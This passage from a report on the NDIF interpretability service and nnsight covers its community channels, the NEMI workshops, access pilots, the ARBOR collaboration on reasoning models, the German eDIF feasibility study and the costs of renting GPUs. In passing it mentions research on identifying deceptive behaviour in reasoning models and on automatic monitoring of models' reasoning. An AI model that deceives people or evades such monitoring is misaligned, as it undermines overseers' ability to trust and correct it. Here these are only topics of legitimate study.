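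Northeastern's spring course invited students to join an optional study of learning outcomes, which may provide more evidence, but the course page gives no results. Nobody appears to have measured what people learn from the ARENA exercises, NDIF's tutorials or Workbench.

### Discord, the forum and NEMI

Users can ask for help on NDIF's Discord server or on a public forum, which NNsight's guide for AI agents recommends for questions, discussion and troubleshooting. Discord conversations are not on the open web, but McDougall describes getting help there while building the ARENA lesson. The problem was how to make nnsight generate several tokens in a row, and the help came especially from Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, the lead author of the NDIF paper. The Northeastern course had its own channel on the Discord server, and NDIF's *Get Involved* sends volunteers there if they want to contribute code.

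People report problems more publicly on GitHub, where nnsight had 51 open issues (bug reports and requests) in April 2026 and Workbench had 34. Some users fix problems themselves. Dumas, for instance, contributed several corrections to the January 2026 release of nnsight.

The main in-person event connected with the project is the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI), a one-day meeting held each August since 2024. At the first, Fiotto-Kaufman gave a 15-minute talk on nnsight (NEMI, *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series*, 2024). Northeastern hosted the second on 22 August 2025. Its organisers, who included Bau, announced 8 talks, 24 roundtables, 90 posters and more than 200 attendees. The programme set aside an hour after lunch for NDIF and nnsight, combined with sessions that matched participants into teams (NEMI, 2025).

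The 2026 meeting, held on 14 August at Boston University, received over 100 submissions and had nearly 300 attendees, some from as far away as California, the UK and the Netherlands (Boston University, *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, 2026). The organisers listed by NEMI (2026) all came from Boston University except one from MIT, so the workshop no longer depends on Bau's group to run it. The workshop's growth is a sign of interest in interpretability rather than in NDIF. Talks covered subjects such as AI safety and automatic monitoring of models' reasoning, and a panel discussed what interpretability and the natural sciences could learn from each other.

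## Access for researchers without large computing budgets

Researchers who know how to use nnsight still need a machine that can hold the model. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), David Bau put the practical limit on model size for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. NDIF offers larger models for free. According to the grant directory Granted AI, users must have an educational affiliation, accept a service agreement and briefly describe their plans.

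### Pilots, a fellowship and a university network

NDIF has also run programmes to recruit users and train students. It has published no participant numbers for the four below.

| Programme | Offer | Open to | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B pilot (applications closed 31 December 2024) | Free use of Llama 3.1 405B in return for testing the system | Researchers | No published list of studies, but NDIF still hosts the model |
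| Summer engineering fellowship (closed 7 February 2025) | A summer in Boston working on AI research infrastructure | Students | None published |
| Hot-swapping pilot (closed 1 October 2025) | Early access to many more models | Researchers who applied | NDIF now advertises loading models on demand |
| University network | Workshops, tutorials and other training | Researchers and students across the US | None published |

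NDIF told applicants to the 405B pilot that they would not have to deal with distributed systems, job scheduling or GPUs. Prakash and colleagues later used the hosted 405B model in their study of characters' beliefs, so the hosted model could support publishable work. It is unclear whether they took part in the pilot.

The hot-swapping pilot addressed another limitation, that users could study only the models NDIF had chosen to load. Hot-swapping means replacing one loaded model with another while the service keeps running. NDIF also invited applications from people who wanted to study checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Researchers can compare checkpoints to find out when an ability first appears, which is impossible with the finished model alone. By April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertised on-demand access to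 models "including checkpoints". This access is the most concrete outcome of the four programmes, though NDIF has not said how much the pilot's users contributed to it.

The fellowship gave students engineering experience rather than computing time for their own research. It may not have become a regular programme. In April 2026 NDIF had no open positions, but it expected to recruit student research assistants and co-op (work-placement) students.

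NDIF's university partner is the Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN), a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. That figure counts all the network's members, whether or not they use NDIF. NDIF (2023) gave the same figure before the 405B pilot opened, and its June 2026 home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, still did. The grant abstract on HigherGov, a database of government funding, describes a nationwide training programme for every field that large-scale AI affects. NSF also promised training for graduate students and teaching materials for universities and professionals when it announced the award. NDIF now offers workshops that take beginners as far as their first remote experiment, but there is no published count of workshops, attendees or participating network members.

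### ARBOR and the DeepSeek R1 models

On 20 February 2025, Bau's laboratory and Martin Wattenberg's at Harvard launched ARBOR (Analysis of Reasoning Behavior through Open Research), a collaboration to study reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models*, Bau said that laboratories tend to examine the same basic features of each new model separately and then publish similar papers. ARBOR was meant to reduce this duplication by doing the basic work in public.

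Anyone from a university or company could join through discussion boards linked from the project's GitHub page. More than 30 people had joined by the time of the article. Early discussions covered how to identify deceptive behaviour, how reasoning branches, and how models check their work and backtrack. The organisers hoped the discussions would lead to published research.

On launch day, NDIF announced that it was hosting "DeepSeek R1 8B and 70B" for all researchers. These are Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of the much larger R1. Hosting the 70-billion-parameter model was more valuable, since many researchers could run the smaller one themselves.

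ARBOR does not seem to have published an overview of its results. At least two papers from 2025 address topics from its early discussions, but neither credits ARBOR or NDIF in its acknowledgements. In one of them, *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Wattenberg and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to play a game of combining numbers to reach a target. They then disabled just three of its attention heads and tested it on 300 problems it had previously solved. The model almost always failed to recognise a correct solution and kept searching. These experiments ran on clusters at Harvard and the University of Chicago.

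The other paper, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), examined the same 8-billion-parameter model that NDIF had offered. The researchers looked for patterns in its activations that affect whether it writes "wait", often a sign that it is about to reconsider. Strengthening four of these patterns, one at a time, while the model worked on 100 maths problems made its answers 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed close to the original 81% for three but fell to 61% for the fourth. The project began in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and used computing power from Bau's laboratory.

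There is better evidence that NDIF helped with a third study, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), which looked at what R1-70B and other models refuse to discuss. Its acknowledgements thank NDIF for a platform for reproducible experiments but do not mention ARBOR. The lead author, Can Rager, was working independently but had co-written the 2024 NDIF paper, so the study does not show that the service reached researchers with no previous connection to it. ARBOR clearly attracted participants, but it is much harder to tell whether its open format produced research that the laboratories involved would not have done anyway.

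### An invitation to neuroscientists

NDIF has also looked for users outside computer science. Its poster abstract for the 2026 meeting of FENS, the Federation of European Neuroscience Societies, starts from the problem that nobody can record and change the activity of a whole brain in fine detail. Researchers can do both with an open-weight model. The abstract compares nnsight's interventions to lesion studies, which examine what an animal or person can no longer do after damage to part of the brain, and to optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off.

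Feucht and colleagues disabled groups of attention heads to find out which kinds of copying the model lost, much as neuroscientists do in a lesion study. Setting three neurons in Llama to 10, which changed "truth" to "lie", is closer to optogenetics. The similarity is in the methods, though. A mechanism in a language model can suggest a hypothesis about the brain, but only experiments on people or animals can test it.

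The abstract ends with an invitation for neuroscientists to collaborate, but no resulting study is known so far. Many people at a European meeting could use NDIF's machines only through a collaboration, because researchers without a US affiliation need a US partner. *Remote Execution*, the guide to lmprobe, an independent tool for analysing activations, describes access as "US-only", which is stricter than NDIF's own rule.

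### eDIF, a European counterpart

Bau's 2024 memo presented NDIF as a pilot for a wider system with several providers. In 2025 Irma Heithoff and six colleagues in Germany tested whether NDIF's software could run elsewhere, and they described the result that August in *eDIF*, a feasibility study. They built their service within a master's programme at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences, with support from Heilbronn University. Bau and Emma Bortz, NDIF's outreach manager, gave technical advice, so the study is not fully independent of NDIF. It is still the best available evidence from users that another team collected.

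The main server had eight RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Three models took up all eight:

| Model | GPUs | Memory on those GPUs | Memory for the parameters in 16-bit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 48 GB | 0.25 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 96 GB | 16 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5 | 240 GB | 141 GB |

A running model needs some memory beyond what its parameters take up, but much of the remaining GPU memory was still wasted. GPT-2 occupied a whole GPU because different models could not share one. The team had to work out each model's requirements by trial and error.

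They also tried the software on a cluster at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg with eight AMD GPUs. Most of NDIF's code worked there with small changes, although it normally runs on NVIDIA hardware. The cluster's rules caused more trouble because they did not allow Docker, the system that packages NDIF's software, and they limited how long each job could run, whereas a shared service has to run continuously. Universities that want to copy NDIF may therefore need a dedicated server even if they already have a large cluster.

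The user pilot ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The team advertised by email and on Discord, received 29 applications and chose 16 researchers from seven European countries. It selected people who had expertise in interpretability, needed substantial computing power and had experiments that the server could handle. Participants received tutorial notebooks, including one on gender bias in model outputs, and then worked on their own projects.

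Users rated both onboarding and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. They especially valued being able to run experiments remotely, and many preferred nnsight to TransformerLens for this reason. Activation patching and the logit lens were among the most popular techniques. Use grew during the pilot and passed 700 requests in one day in late June.

About half of those who gave feedback estimated that eDIF saved them 10–30% of their time, 33% estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback but do not state how many. The percentages would fit six respondents, divided into three, two and one. In that case, the 83.3% who had partly integrated the tools into their research would be five people. All the respondents wanted continued access, but people who found the service useful were probably more likely to answer.

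Participants in the pilot mainly used GPT-2, which runs on a laptop, and the 8-billion-parameter model. They used the 70-billion-parameter model only occasionally. The pilot therefore suggests that researchers like a ready-made service, but it is weak evidence that they needed one to study large models.

Downloading activations over the network could take up to 30 minutes, as activations can be large. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token. Saving the output of all 80 layers in 16-bit format takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 131 gigabytes for 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each. Users can avoid much of this downloading by doing calculations on the server and retrieving only the results. Models also froze occasionally, and some that the team had split across several GPUs crashed.

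Participants asked for automatic retries, newer small models such as Qwen and Gemma 3, and a way to switch models during a session. That autumn, NDIF began testing something close to this last request. In August 2025 the German team planned to keep the server open to selected pilot users and was negotiating access to a cluster of H200s.

### Renting a server instead

Researchers can also rent GPUs by the hour instead of using a shared service. One independent researcher rented eight H100s to test Llama 3.1 405B for introspection. The budget covered only two concepts, and all 400 trials failed the strict test. The researcher did not explain why they rented hardware instead of using NDIF.

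Rental prices vary between providers and change often. At an illustrative rate of $3 per GPU per hour, eight H100s would cost $24 an hour, $192 for an eight-hour day and about $17,000 for a month of continuous use. The uncompressed 405B model would need two such servers, which would double the price. A short, well-planned experiment can be affordable, but researchers also pay for the servers while they fix code or decide what to try next. Eligible researchers can test another concept on NDIF without paying.

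Renting hardware gives researchers a wider choice of models than NDIF does. They can use any open-weight model that fits on hardware they can afford, including the trillion-parameter models that are too large for NDIF's biggest machine without compression. NDIF's on-demand loading widens its own choice of smaller models, but users still have to share its 32 GPUs.

NDIF users may have to wait for other people's jobs to finish or for a model to load. They can run fewer remote jobs by saving results, which lmprobe does automatically by keeping activations on the user's computer for later analyses. Researchers who rent a server have no queue once it starts, but they have to set it up and copy the model onto it before they can use it. Even the compressed 405B model takes 54 minutes to download at one gigabit per second, and renters usually pay for that time.

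Researchers who rent a server also have more control over the software, because they can keep the same versions until a study is finished. When NDIF moved its hosted models to nnsight 0.4 in February 2025, users had to update their own copies before they could run remote experiments. The introspection researcher published the code and server settings, so anyone willing to pay for similar hardware can repeat the test.
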